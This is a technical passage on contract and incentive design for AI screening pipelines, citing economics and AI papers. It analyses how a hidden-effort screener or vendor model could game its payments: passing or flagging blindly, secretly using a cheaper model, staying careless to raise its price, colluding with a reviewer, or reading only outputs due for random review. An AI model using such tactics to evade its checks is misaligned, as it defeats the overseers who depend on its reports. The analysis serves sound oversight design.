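So far, we have assumed that the reviewer is always right. Suppose instead that it confirms 90% of the real faults it receives and wrongly confirms a fault in 5% of the sound outputs. The reasoning stage in Claude Code had similar rates, about 89% and 5%.

The screener's incentives depend on what a flag earns on average. For the earlier results to hold, a flag on a faulty output must still be worth $5.88 and a flag on a sound one must still cost $0.12. Write *u* for the share of real faults that the reviewer confirms, *v* for the share of sound outputs, and *B*′ and *f*′ for the new payments. Then

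*uB*′ − (1 − *u*)*f*′ = *B* and (1 − *v*)*f*′ − *vB*′ = *f*.

Adding these equations gives

*B*′ + *f*′ = (*B* + *f*) / (*u* − *v*).

The difference in payoff between a confirmed and an overturned flag rises from $6.00 to $6.00 / 0.85, or $7.06. Substituting this for *B*′ + *f*′ in *f*′ = *f* + *v*(*B*′ + *f*′) gives a charge of $0.47, which leaves a bonus of $6.59.

The bonus has risen by 12%, while the charge has almost quadrupled because someone who flags sound outputs blindly now collects a bonus on one in twenty of them. These bonuses average $0.33 per flag, which the charge has to cancel. Under limited liability with item-by-item settlement, a pass has to earn as much as the charge, so the rent rises from $1,200 to about $4,700 a day, and total pay from $2,200 to about $5,700.

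Almost all of this increase comes from false confirmations. If the reviewer overlooked 10% of the real faults but never confirmed a sound output, the bonus would be $6.55, the charge would remain $0.12 and the rent would still be $1,200. If it confirmed every real fault along with 5% of the sound outputs, the rent would be about $4,400. Making the reviewer reluctant to confirm anything would be expensive, because each caught fault that it lets through does $1,000 of damage. But a cheap second look at confirmed flags, which number fewer than 200 a day, could pay for itself.

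The calculation assumes that the reviewer's error rates don't depend on who chose the outputs. In practice, the sound outputs that a careful screener flags will often look suspicious to the reviewer too, while most of those a blind screener flags will look harmless. The reviewer would then confirm more than 5% of the careful screener's false flags, or fewer than 5% of the blind screener's. Either difference strengthens the incentive to screen carefully, so a charge based on the average may be higher than necessary. A reviewer that sees the flag and defers to it weakens that incentive, and the required payments grow without limit as *v* approaches *u*.

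### A vendor's hidden choice of model and tokens

The screener in the example either makes the full effort or none. A vendor has more options, because it can run a weaker model, let a strong model reason for less time, or do both. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, model this choice. An agent secretly picks a language model *m* and a number of tokens *x*, and the principal sees only the quality of the answers, measured as accuracy. For each model, quality rises with tokens and then levels off:

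*q*(*x*) = *M*(1 − e<sup>−*kx*</sup>).

*M* is the highest accuracy that the model can reach, and *k* measures how quickly it gets there. Reasoning models also need some "burn-in" tokens before they produce any correct answers, and the vendor has to pay for these tokens as a fixed cost.

The principal offers a linear contract, a share α of the value of the output. If each token costs *c*<sub>m</sub>, the agent keeps α*q*(*x*) − *c*<sub>m</sub>*x*. It buys tokens until the next one costs more than it brings in, which happens at

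*x* = (1/*k*) ln(α/τ), where τ = *c*<sub>m</sub> / (*Mk*).

Below the share τ, even the first token isn't worth buying. Above it, more pay produces more tokens, but with diminishing returns.

If the cheap model becomes worth using at a lower share than the strong one, the agent uses the cheap model first and may switch to the strong one at a higher share, where both models earn it the same profit. Sreenivas and Larson call this share the switching threshold. If the strong model becomes worth using first, it is the better choice at every share, at least when burn-in costs don't interfere.

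For any one model, the principal's best share is √τ, where τ is the smallest share at which the agent would start work. If τ is 1%, the best share is 10%, and the agent then reaches 90% of the model's highest accuracy. But the share also affects which model the agent uses. When √τ for the strong model is below the share at which the agent switches to that model, the principal has to offer the switching share or accept the cheap model.

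This makes a considerable difference for two versions of Llama 3.2 that Sreenivas and Larson measured on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The models had one and three billion parameters, and the larger one cost four times as much per token. The switching threshold from their fitted curves is 37%. A principal who assumed the agent would use the larger model would offer about 23%, but the agent would use the smaller one and get about 46% of the answers right. Accuracy jumps from about 47% just below the threshold to about 70% just above it. The higher share is worth paying, because the principal keeps the equivalent of about 45 points of accuracy at the threshold, compared with 37 at the best share for the smaller model.

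Sreenivas and Larson tested the theory on six small open-weight models, using MATH and the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. A learning algorithm played the agent and learned by trial which model and token budget paid best. In the ten pairings with a switching threshold between 0 and 1, the algorithm switched models at a share within about 16% of the predicted one. In the other four, it always used the model the theory predicted. A second algorithm played the principal. It tried 21 shares over 3,000 rounds, and for the two Llama models it settled close to the share predicted to be best.

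The formulas describe the measured curves well, but these results are weaker evidence about real vendors. The researchers set most of the prices so that a threshold would exist, and they gave the agent's algorithm the mathematical terms that appear in the theory's solution. A version without those terms showed similar trends but took longer to learn. When larger language models played the agent, they moved towards the stronger model as the share rose, but all of them bought fewer tokens than would have been most profitable.

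The theory carries over to screening because the bonus and charge derived earlier already form a linear contract. Write *S* for the stake on each side of an unread output, so that *S* = π*B* = (1 − π)*f*. The screener's expected pay per item is then

π*hB* − (1 − π)*af* = *S*(*h* − *a*).

Pay is proportional to *h* − *a*, which takes the place of accuracy.

A bonus of $5.88 may also be far too small if the vendor has a cheaper way to screen. Suppose the careful screening in the example requires a strong model at $0.10 an item, and a weak model at $0.02 an item would flag 70% of the faults and 10% of the sound outputs. With the $5.88 bonus and $0.12 charge, the strong model earns the vendor nothing after costs, while the weak one earns $0.05 an item, or about $500 a day, so the vendor would use the weak one. The designer would then have 60 misses and 1,120 reviews a day, costing $71,200, instead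 of 20 misses and 670 reviews, costing $26,700.

To prevent this, the stake must be at least the difference in cost divided by the difference in *h* − *a*. Ezra and colleagues use the same ratio, with the chance of success in place of *h* − *a*, for the payment that leaves an agent indifferent between two actions. Here the ratio is $0.08 / 0.25, or $0.32, which makes the bonus $16 and the charge $0.33. With item-by-item settlement and no payment below zero, this costs about $6,000 a day. An $18.21 bonus with a $0.15 charge reduces the cost to about $4,700 and still makes proper screening more profitable than using the weak model or any of the effortless strategies. Either scheme costs much less than the damage the weak model would let through. The designer should therefore calculate the bonus against the best cheap model on the market, and recalculate it when a better one appears.

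### Risk and missing information

A risk-averse screener dislikes pay that depends on luck. Passing everything carries no risk under the original bonus and charge, so the designer has to offer extra pay to make careful work attractive. The extra is small for a screener that checks 10,000 outputs a day, because its daily pay for careful work averages $1,000 and typically varies by about $78. Luck matters much more for a human who reads 100 outputs a day, who can expect 1.8 catches and will find none about one day in six. Settling weekly instead of daily would reduce this variation.

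Averaging over more outputs doesn't help with changes in the base rate, which affect every output at once. If the producer made only 100 faults one day, the careful screener would earn about $470 for $1,000 worth of effort. Rare bonuses are unattractive for the same reason. Ezra and colleagues exclude contracts that pay a huge sum with a tiny probability from their model, because few agents would accept them in practice.

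More accurate review also reduces the screener's risk of losing out to wrong verdicts. In principle, an employer might pay for better monitoring as insurance for honest workers. Dickens and colleagues doubt that this explains much of the monitoring in real firms, and point out that workers strongly objected to more accurate monitoring by computer. The workers may have been objecting to surveillance rather than accuracy, in which case the objection wouldn't apply to better verdicts on flags.

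The designer may also not know *c*, *h* or *a*, which affect the size of the payments but not their ratio. *B*/*f* is always (1 − π)/π, which depends only on the base rate and is 49 in the example. If careful reading really costs $0.15, the bonus has to be $8.82 instead of $5.88. If *h* − *a* is really 0.6, it has to be $8.33. In both cases the charge rises in proportion.

A designer who is unsure how much to pay should err on the side of paying too much. Doubling every payment in the limited-liability scheme costs an extra $2,200 a day. Paying slightly too little could remove the screener's incentive to be careful, and a screener that then passed everything would cost the designer about $170,000 a day more than a careful one.

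The designer can also search for the right level by raising the bonus and the charge in a fixed ratio and counting confirmed flags. In the example, the count should jump from nearly none, or from the 13 that random flagging finds, to about 180 once the bonus and charge are large enough. If a vendor can choose among several models, the count may jump again at higher levels, so the designer shouldn't stop at the first jump.

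A screener that understands the procedure could stay careless for a while to drive the price up. Sreenivas and Larson didn't face this problem because they froze the agent before the principal began to learn. Agarwal and colleagues let the solver and auditor keep adapting while a controller tries out different rewards, but the designer trains both models on the current rewards. An outside vendor can plan further ahead, so a designer buying from one would do better to estimate *h* and *a* from a validation sample and *c* from published token prices, and to fix the payments before the contract starts.

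## Getting honest routing as well as careful work

The payments derived so far are based on a yes-or-no finding from a careful screener. But a screener that has read an output usually ends up with a degree of suspicion, which only it knows, and must then decide whether to flag or pass the output. A contract that gets the screener to read carefully doesn't necessarily get it to flag at the level of suspicion the designer would choose.

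### Where each side draws the line

Let *p* be the probability that an output is faulty, given what a careful reading has shown. A review costs $10 and prevents a $1,000 loss if there is a fault, so the designer wants a flag whenever *p* is above 1%. In general, the threshold is the cost of a review divided by the average loss it prevents when the output is faulty. If the reviewer recognised only 90% of real faults, that average would be $900 and the threshold would be about 1.1%.

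The screener looks at its own stakes. A flag earns the bonus *B* with probability *p* and costs the charge *f* otherwise, while a pass earns nothing. It therefore flags when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*f*, or

*p* > *f* / (*B* + *f*).

With the smallest payments that induce care, $5.88 and $0.12, this threshold is 0.12 / 6.00, or 2%, which is also the base rate. Substituting the formulas for *B* and *f* shows that the threshold always equals the base rate at the smallest payments. This is because those payments make flagging an unread output break even on average, and the probability that an unread output is faulty is the base rate.

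So the cheapest contract that gets the screener to read carefully has it flag outputs with more than a 2% chance of being faulty, while the designer wants the threshold at 1%. This does no harm if every output's chance of being faulty is well above or well below both thresholds. But suppose that 800 of the 9,330 outputs a careful screener passes look slightly odd, and that 12 of those 800 (1.5%) are faulty. The table shows what a day's flags would be worth to the designer and to the screener.

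| Suspicion after reading | Outputs | Faulty | Designer's net saving from review | Screener's gain from flagging at $5.88 / $0.12 | Screener's gain from flagging at $13.51 / $0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 27% | 670 | 180 | $173,300 | $1,000 | $2,364 |
| 1.5% | 800 | 12 | $4,000 | −$24 | $55 |
| About 0.1% | 8,530 | 8 | −$77,300 | −$976 | −$1,055 |

Under the smallest payments, the screener reads everything, notices the 800 outputs that look odd and passes them, because flagging them would cost it $24. The designer loses $4,000 a day. Raising both payments in the same proportion doesn't help, since the threshold depends only on their ratio.

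The screener can also send too many outputs to the reviewer. If only 0.5% of outputs were faulty, the smallest payments would set the threshold at 0.5%, and the screener would send the reviewer outputs that weren't worth $10 to check. The two thresholds match only when the base rate is 1%.

### Changing the ratio

To move the screener's threshold to 1%, the designer has to make the bonus 99 times the charge. The payments must also keep careful work at least as profitable as flagging everything, which is now the more tempting of the effortless strategies because bonuses are larger relative to charges. Using the inequality from the previous section with *B* = 99*f*,

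(1 − π)(1 − *a*)*f* − π(1 − *h*) × 99*f* = 0.733*f* ≥ 0.10,

so the charge has to be about $0.14 (more precisely, $0.1364) and the bonus $13.51.

These amounts still use the hit rate and false-flag rate of a screener with a 2% threshold. Once the screener also flags all 800 of the odd outputs, *h* rises from 90% to 96% and *a* from 5% to 13%. With these new rates, the bonus is $12.81 and the charge is $0.13. The old payments were slightly higher than necessary but still sufficient, because a careful screener can always keep flagging only the outputs it flagged before, and any contract that made that worthwhile still does. However, the reviewer's workload more than doubles, from 670 items a day to 1,470.

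The last column of the table is 1.36% of the designer's saving in every row. A result in Clark and Reggiani (2021), *Contracts for acquiring information*, explains why. They study an agent who gathers information at a cost and then makes a decision for a principal. When neither side minds risk, a contract leads to the best possible outcome if it pays the agent a large enough fraction of the principal's payoff, minus a transfer that depends only on the true state of the world. The transfer doesn't affect the agent's behaviour because the agent can't influence the state. A small fraction can be enough if the agent soon reaches its maximum effort, as the screener does here.

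Without the transfer, a screener that bore 1.36% of the designer's costs would pay $13.64 for each miss, so somebody would have to find the misses. The transfer credits the screener with $13.64 for every faulty output, whatever the screener decided. The screener then nets zero for a miss and $13.51 for a catch, which is $13.64 minus 1.36% of the review cost. Passes earn nothing whether or not they are faulty, so the designer can run the scheme without knowing which passes are faulty.

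Honest routing costs more when the screener can't be charged and the designer settles each item separately. The recomputed payments, raised so that none is negative, total about $3,600 a day instead of $2,200. They are still worthwhile because the better routing saves $4,000. However, this example doesn't require a threshold as low as 1%. A threshold just under 1.5% would send the reviewer the same outputs and reduce the screener's pay to about $2,700.

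When suspicion is spread more evenly, the designer's best threshold is also somewhat above 1%. Outputs just above 1% are barely worth reviewing, so passing them does almost no harm, and each increase in the threshold towards 2% lowers the screener's rent. Clark and Reggiani find the same kind of compromise in their general model, where the best contract may include a distortion once some payments are at the lowest level the agent's limited liability allows.

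### Asking for a probability

The designer could instead ask the screener how likely each output is to be faulty, and use the answers to decide what to review. This works only if the payment rewards honest answers. A payment rule based on the reported probability and whether the output is actually faulty is a proper scoring rule if, whatever the screener believes, no report has a higher expected payment than the honest one.

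The best-known example is the quadratic rule. It pays *K*[1 − (*x* − *r*)²], where *K* is the largest possible payment, *r* is the reported probability, and *x* is 1 for a faulty output and 0 for a sound one. If the screener's real suspicion is *p*, its expected payment is

*K*[1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)²].

The report appears only in the last term, so the screener does best to set *r* equal to *p*.

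Screeners need an incentive to work carefully as well as to report honestly, because a screener that reads nothing can honestly report 2% for every output. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, point out that a proper scoring rule may pay too little to make research worthwhile, and that proper rules differ greatly in how much they reward it. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of an expert who can flip a coin of unknown bias, at a cost per flip, before forecasting the next flip. The expert forecasts honestly under every proper rule, but the number of flips depends on the rule.

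Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, find the scoring rule that rewards effort most when every payment must lie between zero and a fixed maximum. In their model, the forecaster either makes an effort and learns something or keeps its prior belief, which for the screener is the base rate. They prove that the best rule is V-shaped. Leaving aside amounts that depend only on the truth, a plot of the forecaster's expected pay against its belief is two straight lines that meet at the prior. The forecaster gets one bet on the truth for any report above the prior and another for any report below it.

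The $5.88 bonus and $0.12 charge form a rule of this kind, with "no bet" as the choice below 2%. When payments are capped, the rule that rewards effort most changes direction at the base rate, wherever the designer wants the threshold. The conflict between effort and routing is therefore not specific to this bonus and charge.

The quadratic rule rewards effort much less in the running example. For each dollar of the maximum payment, careful reading raises the screener's expected pay by about 1.7 cents under the V-shaped rule and 0.44 cents under the quadratic one. The maximum payment under the quadratic rule must therefore be about $22.50 to cover $0.10 of effort. A screener that reported 2% for everything would then earn about $22 an item, which is more than the $20 an item the designer loses by having no checks at all. Subtracting a fixed amount from each payment would fix that, but only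 if the screener can accept negative payments.

Li and colleagues prove that the quadratic rule's shortfall can be arbitrarily large when even the best rule provides little incentive, as is typical with rare faults. The V-shaped rule requires the designer to know the base rate, however, and they also show that among rules that don't use that information, the quadratic rule's worst case is within a factor of 32 of the best available, which is a loose guarantee. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) shows that the quadratic and logarithmic rules are each optimal under some forms of uncertainty about exactly what effort would reveal.

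All these rules pay for a report according to whether the output is actually bad, but the pipeline has a verdict only on outputs the reviewer sees. The designer can still get honest reports by offering a small menu of bets. Suppose the screener can pass an output, mark it "doubtful", or flag it, and both marks lead to a review. If the reviewer finds the output bad, the screener earns a bonus of $0.99 for "doubtful" or $6.42 for a flag. If not, the screener is charged $0.01 or $0.12. "Doubtful" pays better than a pass when the screener puts the chance of a bad output above 1%, and a flag pays better than "doubtful" above 2%. The flag supplies nearly all of the reward for effort, and the designer learns about the 800 odd outputs from the small bet.

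| Contract | Reviews | Misses | Screener's pay | Daily cost to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag at $5.88 / $0.12 | 670 | 20 | $2,200 | $28,900 |
| Flag at $12.81 / $0.13 | 1,470 | 8 | $3,600 | $26,300 |
| "Doubtful" or full flag | 1,470 | 8 | $2,300 | $25,000 |

The pay figures assume that each item is settled separately and that no payment falls below zero. The menu is the cheapest arrangement, but it rewards honest routing very little. Marking an odd output "doubtful" gains the screener half a cent on average, compared with about seven cents for flagging it under a single bonus with a 1% threshold. Even a slight wish to spare the reviewer would outweigh half a cent. The designer can make the small bet larger, but that means paying the screener more rent.

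A menu can also help the reviewer decide what to read first. If the contract with a $13.51 bonus and a $0.14 charge added an "urgent" flag with a $15.51 bonus and a $0.64 charge, the screener would choose that flag only for outputs with a suspicion above 20%.

Li and colleagues show that when a screener checks each output for several kinds of fault, scoring it on each kind and adding up the results can waste most of the incentive for effort. In their example, an output has *n* features, and effort reveals the truth about each with probability 1/*n*. A forecaster who makes the effort then learns about one feature on average, and adding up the scores rewards that discovery with only about 1/*n* of the maximum payment. If the forecaster may choose one feature after looking and have the whole payment depend on it, the incentive no longer shrinks as *n* grows.

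### Screeners who dislike risk

A rule that is proper for someone who cares only about average pay may not be proper for someone who dislikes risk. In Liu and Saona's example, an analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success is paid by a quadratic rule with a maximum of 100. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an expected 81.25. Reporting 50% pays 75 either way, so a cautious enough analyst will report 50%.

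Passing an item is the safe choice under a bonus and a charge, so cautious screeners flag too few. Liu and Saona model risk aversion with an exponential utility function. With that function and the $13.51 and $0.14 contract, a screener who would accept $4.63 in place of an even chance of winning $13.51 would flag an item only when its chance of being faulty exceeds 1.8%, which would undo most of the repair. Few people are that cautious about such small sums, but the effect could matter for a reviewer of rare, serious faults whose bonuses run to hundreds of dollars.

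If the designer knows how cautious the screener is, they can use Liu and Saona's formulas to adjust the payments and restore honest reporting. In the two-outcome case, the rule that best rewards effort still has its turning point at the prior. If the designer doesn't know, ordinary payments can do very little. In Liu and Saona's model, the rules that remain proper for every degree of risk aversion essentially reward the screener for naming the more likely outcome. Even the outputs a careful screener flags are only 27% likely to be faulty, so the screener would report "not faulty" even for those. Liu and Saona mention a solution from earlier work, which is to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize. Everyone prefers a higher chance of the same prize, whatever their attitude to risk.

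### Experts who diagnose and treat

Economists have long studied this problem. According to Clark and Reggiani, the first study of how best to pay for information was Demski and Sappington's *Delegated Expertise* (1987). They summarize its basic point as being that hidden effort in planning creates a problem in carrying out the plan, even if carrying it out takes no effort. The principal ties an expert's pay to the results of the expert's decisions, because those results are evidence of how carefully the expert planned, and the pay then affects the decisions. Similarly, pressing "flag" takes the screener no effort, but the payments that reward reading also determine when it flags. *Principal and Expert Agent* (Malcomson 2009) gives conditions under which the principal gains by distorting decisions in this way, and others under which rewarding careful planning doesn't conflict with getting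 good decisions.

The closest match to a screening stage is the expert in Bester and Dahm's *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (2018). A customer has either a minor problem, which a cheap treatment solves, or a major one, which needs an expensive treatment. The expert can pay for a diagnosis that is right with probability σ, but the customer sees neither the effort nor the finding. If the cheap treatment fails, the expert provides the expensive one later, with a discount factor δ that equals 1 when the delay doesn't matter. Only the customer knows whether the cheap treatment worked, and may lie about it.

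If diagnosis were free, an expert with equal markups, meaning the same profit on either treatment, would report honestly. But Bester and Dahm show that equal markups never induce a costly diagnosis, because the expert earns the same profit without one. They instead base the price of starting with the cheap treatment on its expected cost before any diagnosis, including the cost of the expensive treatment that may have to follow. The expert then gains by using the cheap treatment where it will work. As with the smallest bonus and charge, an expert who skips the diagnosis earns the same from either choice.

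This induces diagnosis if the diagnosis costs at most *q*(1 − *q*)(2σ − 1)δ*T*, where *q* is the probability of a minor problem and *T* is the cost of the expensive treatment. Bester and Dahm prove that unless δ = 1, contracts cannot secure a diagnosis in every case where it is worth its cost. Suppose a cure is worth $100, the treatments cost $10 and $40, the diagnosis is 90% accurate, δ is 0.8 and 42% of problems are minor. Diagnosis is then worthwhile if it costs up to about $10.06, but no contract can induce it if it costs more than about $6.24.

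The gap arises because the customer also needs a reason to report honestly. When delay is costly, the expert should earn much less after a failure, but a customer who paid less after a failure would always report a failure. The problem would disappear if both sides could verify failure.

It also disappears, for any δ, if one expert diagnoses and another treats. The diagnosing expert's pay can then reflect the full gain or loss from the decision, because the treating expert receives whatever the diagnosing expert forfeits. The customer pays the same total in every case, so they have no reason to lie.

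A screener that cannot fix faults is like the diagnosing expert, so this more favourable result is the relevant one. It assumes that the two experts don't collude, so a designer would have to prevent collusion between the screener and reviewer. The arrangement for forfeited pay is harder to copy, because Bester and Dahm's treating expert only carries out the prescribed treatment, whereas a reviewer that received the screener's lost bonuses would have a reason to overturn flags. The money would have to go to someone with no influence over the verdicts.

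Bester and Dahm's model also differs in which decisions can be checked afterward. Their customer learns whether a cheap treatment was enough, because a major problem would persist, but never learns whether an expensive treatment was necessary. In a screening pipeline, it is the flags that can be checked, so the contracts above attach the rewards and charges to them.

A result from Bester and Dahm explains why the conflict over routing didn't appear earlier. With two possible findings and two treatments, any contract that gets an expert to diagnose also gets the expert to use the diagnosis honestly, since nobody would work to get a finding and then ignore it. They note that this need not hold with more findings and treatments, because an expert may diagnose and then be honest about only some of the findings. The screener does this when it reads all 10,000 outputs, flags the 670 worst and passes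 the 800 that are odd.

Models of gatekeepers, such as family doctors who can treat a patient or refer them to a specialist, also deal with routing. In *Gatekeepers at Work*, Freeman, Savva and Scholtes explain that the gatekeeper weighs the specialists' time against the consequences of failing to solve the problem, which implies a best referral rate for the whole system. For the screener in the example, that rate is 14.7%. In *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services*, Shumsky and Pinker (2003) find that when only the gatekeeper knows how complex each case is, paying gatekeepers according to their referral rates doesn't always achieve the best result for the firm. The firm may also need to pay a bonus for the number of customers served.

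Neither payment would be enough for a screener whose effort is hidden. It could meet the target exactly by flagging 14.7% of outputs at random, and a bonus for volume would encourage it to read faster. A gatekeeper who treats patients also has a stake in each case they keep, because the treatment may fail. The screener does nothing to the outputs it passes, so it has no failed treatments to count against it.

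Making the gatekeeper pay for referrals doesn't solve the problem either. *Health Service Gatekeepers* (2004) finds that giving gatekeepers a fixed fee from which they must cover treatment costs makes their incentives too strong when treatment is worth more than its expected cost. The equivalent for a screener would be a fixed budget from which it paid for reviews. Unless someone also charged it for misses, it would keep the most money by never flagging anything.

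## Reviewing a random share of what was passed

The payments described so far depend only on outputs the screener flagged, because the reviewer sees nothing else. They can make careful screening worthwhile, but the designer can't see what the screener missed. If the designer also sends a random share ρ of the passed outputs to the reviewer, they can charge the screener for the misses the reviewer finds and estimate how many others there are.

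### The protocol

Agarwal and colleagues describe such a procedure in an appendix, for use while a producer and a screener are both being trained. Each task goes through the following steps.

1. The producer submits an answer or declines to. A refusal counts as a separate outcome and doesn't go to the reviewer.
2. The screener reads the answer and flags or passes it.
3. The reviewer judges every flagged answer.
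4. A random draw sends each passed answer to the reviewer with probability ρ.
5. Rewards depend on the flag and the verdict, which leaves four cases: a confirmed flag, an overturned flag, a miss exposed by random review, and a confirmed pass.

If nobody reviewed the screener's decision to pass an item, that decision has no verdict, and the designer should not record it as sound. When a review finds a problem that the screener missed, the problem can count against both the producer and the screener.

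The draw takes place after the answer and the flag are final, so neither model can act on the result. If the screener in the running example had a list of the 5% of outputs due for random review, it could read those 500 for $50 and pass the rest unread. Its reviewed passes would look as good as a careful screener's. It is also sensible to hide from the reviewer which items were drawn at random. Only about one in 470 of a careful screener's passes is faulty, so a reviewer who recognised the random items would have little reason to read them closely. When they are mixed with the flagged outputs, about 16% of the queue is faulty.

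A faulty answer now reaches the reviewer with probability *h* + (1 − *h*)ρ, which is at least ρ whatever the screener does. At ρ = 5%, this probability is 90.5% with a careful screener and 5% with one that passes everything. If the reviewer is always right, the penalty for a fault has to be about 1.1 times what the producer gains from it with the careful screener, and 20 times with the one that passes everything. Random review therefore limits the harm a careless screener can do to the producer's training, but it is a weak substitute for careful screening.

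Agarwal and colleagues propose the protocol but report no test of it. In their coding experiments, they ran the producer's programs against a set of tests, so they could identify the screener's misses without random review. They also warn that their analysis of the simpler game between producer and screener doesn't apply to this protocol. The reward calculations below are therefore simple arithmetic that assumes the screener responds to expected reward, and nobody has yet shown that a trained model does so under random review.

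### Trading catch bonuses for miss charges

Let *m* be the charge for an exposed miss. Passing a faulty output now costs the screener ρ*m* on average. Flagging it earns the bonus *b* and avoids that cost, so the difference between the two is *b* + ρ*m*. The charge *f* for an overturned flag stays at $0.12. The conditions for careful work are therefore the same as in the scheme without random review, with *b* + ρ*m* in place of the bonus:

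*b* + ρ*m* = *c* / (π(*h* − *a*)) = $5.88.

The screener's effort depends only on the sum, so the designer can replace some or all of the catch bonus with a miss charge. The sum also determines the screener's threshold for flagging. To get the 1% threshold from the previous section, the designer would set the sum at $13.51 and the charge for an overturned flag at $0.14.

The table gives the miss charge that would replace the $5.88 bonus entirely. The review costs are for a careful screener, which passes 9,330 outputs a day.

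| Share of passes reviewed | Daily cost of these reviews | Miss charge | Exposed misses a day, careful screener | Exposed misses a day, passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $9 | $58,824 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 1% | $933 | $588 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 5% | $4,665 | $118 | 1 | 10 |
| 11.8% | $10,976 | $50 | 2.4 | 23.5 |

If the designer can't charge more than $50 for a miss, they have to review about 12% of the passes, which costs about $11,000 a day. Each miss exposed avoids a $1,000 loss, but reviewing a random pass from a careful screener costs $10 and saves only $2.14 on average. Keeping part of the bonus is much cheaper. With 1% review and a $50 charge, a bonus of $5.38 is enough.

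The designer can't replace the bonus if they settle each output separately and never pay less than zero. The screener then gets at least $0 for missing a fault, so they have to get at least $5.88 for catching one. To put $118 at stake on each pass, the designer would have to pay $118 for every unreviewed pass, or more than $1 million a day.

Charging a screener for misses makes sense when the charges are deducted from a larger sum, such as a daily fee. Suppose the designer reviews 5% of passes, pays $1,176 a day and offers no catch bonus. A careful screener loses $118 for its one exposed miss and $59 for overturned flags, leaving about $1,000 to cover its effort. A screener that passes everything would average ten exposed misses and lose the whole fee. A screener that flags everything would also lose the whole fee.

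These are averages, and luck matters more here than with catch bonuses because a few large charges replace many small payments. A screener that passes everything keeps some of the fee on days with fewer than ten exposed misses, and the designer can't collect charges beyond the fee on days with more. If faults occur independently, this is worth about $147 a day to the screener at 5% review and about $318 at 1%, compared with $34 under catch bonuses. Settling weekly or monthly reduces the problem, as does a slightly higher charge.

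A mixture of bonus and charge can remove another kind of risk. A screener paid by the catch earns less when the producer makes fewer faults, while one that pays for its misses earns more. The two effects cancel out when

*hb* − (1 − *h*)ρ*m* = −*af*,

because a faulty output and a sound one then bring a careful screener the same expected payment. In the example, this requires a bonus of $0.58 and a ρ*m* of $5.30, so the miss charge at 5% review is $106. With a fixed fee of about $1,060, a careful screener would cover its $1,000 of effort whether the day brought 100 faults or 300. Catch bonuses alone would leave it with about $470 on the day with 100. This mixture also removes a vendor's financial interest in the producer's faults, which would matter if the vendor could influence the producer.

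In this example, though, random review is an expensive way to motivate effort. Bonuses and charges on flagged outputs motivate the same effort without random review and leave the screener a rent of at most $1,200 a day, compared with $4,665 for reviewing 5% of passes. The information that random review gives the designer is a stronger reason to use it.

### Why inspection looks almost free in theory

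The review cost in the table falls towards zero as the miss charge rises. At a review rate of 0.01%, the designer reviews about one pass a day for $9, and the expected charge is the same as before. But a screener that passed everything would be caught only about once every 50 days, and a careful screener would lose $58,824 about once every 500 days for a miss it couldn't have avoided.

Saig and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their model, the provider chooses which AI model to run, and the customer can't observe that choice. The customer sees a free but coarse signal of quality, such as the length of an answer, and can then pay for a more informative inspection. The contract sets which signals lead to an inspection, what the provider earns without one, and what it earns for each inspection result. No payment can be negative.

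One of their examples shows the cost of always inspecting. An agent can idle for free or do work that costs it $1 and is worth $2 to the principal. The principal's free signal is the same either way, but a $1 inspection reveals whether the agent worked. If the principal always inspects and pays $1 for work, the payment and the inspection use up its $2 gain. The principal can instead inspect with probability *p* and pay $1/*p* when it finds that the agent worked. The agent still expects $1 for working, so it works, and the principal keeps $1 − *p* on average, which is 99 cents at *p* = 1%. A smaller positive *p* is always better for the principal, so there is no best contract.

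Saig and colleagues show that the same thing happens whenever the customer can commit to random inspection and pay unlimited amounts. Unless the best contract would leave out the costly inspections even if they were free, there is a sequence of contracts whose value to the customer approaches what it would be with free inspection. Along this sequence, the payments grow without limit and the chance of receiving one approaches zero. No real customer has the budget for this, and even a slightly risk-averse provider would refuse. Saig and colleagues consider two ways to rule out such contracts.

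One possible restriction is that the customer cannot commit to an inspection probability. The provider then believes that inspection will be random only if the customer would be equally happy to inspect or not when the time came. The other restriction is that, for a given signal, the provider can never earn more after an inspection than without one. This fits cases where inspection mostly reveals problems, such as hidden bugs. Each restriction guarantees that a best contract exists. Under either, random inspection never costs the customer more than a fixed rule does, and in some cases it costs less. How large the savings can be is an open question. There are none in the $2 example, because either restriction takes the customer back to zero.

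Both restrictions apply to a screening pipeline. A daily fee of $1,176 can cover a miss charge of at most $1,176, so the designer has to review at least 0.5% of passes, or about 47 a day. In practice the designer would have to review more, because the first miss found in a day would use up the whole fee and a second would cost the screener nothing.

Commitment is a problem because the designer loses about $8 on each random pass it reviews from a careful screener. A designer looking only at that day's costs would skip the reviews, and the screener would eventually notice. If the designer keeps the charges it collects, it is willing to review a careful screener's passes when the miss charge is at least $3,665, because a 0.21% chance of saving $1,000 and collecting $3,665 is worth $10. At that charge, reviewing 0.16% of passes, or 15 a day, is enough to motivate care. But a careful screener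 would lose more than three days' pay about once a month, and the designer would profit from every miss it claimed to have found.

Making the commitment verifiable is simpler. The designer can use software to draw the sample from a random seed. It gives the screener a cryptographic hash of the seed before work starts and reveals the seed after the decisions are final. The screener can then check that the designer drew the sample as promised, but it also needs to see the verdicts to know that the reviews took place.

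### Deciding where to inspect

A designer can review different kinds of pass at different rates. For fixed inspection rules, Saig and colleagues find two cases in which the best contract can be computed efficiently. In the first, the provider has only a few models to choose from, and the customer never needs to inspect more kinds of signal than there are models. In the second, the inspection result is independent of the coarse signal, as when the customer runs a second set of randomly chosen tests, and better models tend to score higher on both. If the customer wants the provider to use its most expensive model, the best contract then needs at most two different payments, one for a coarse signal that the customer doesn't inspect and one for an inspection result.

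Outside these cases, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently. Even getting within a constant factor of the best value is hard in general. The proof uses a network of points joined by lines. The agent has one good action, plus one bad action for each line. The signal is a random point, and inspecting a point reveals the bad actions on the lines that meet there. To deter every bad action while inspecting as few points as possible, the principal has to find the smallest set of points that touches every line, which is a well-known hard problem. This difficulty doesn't matter for a designer buying from a vendor with five or six models.

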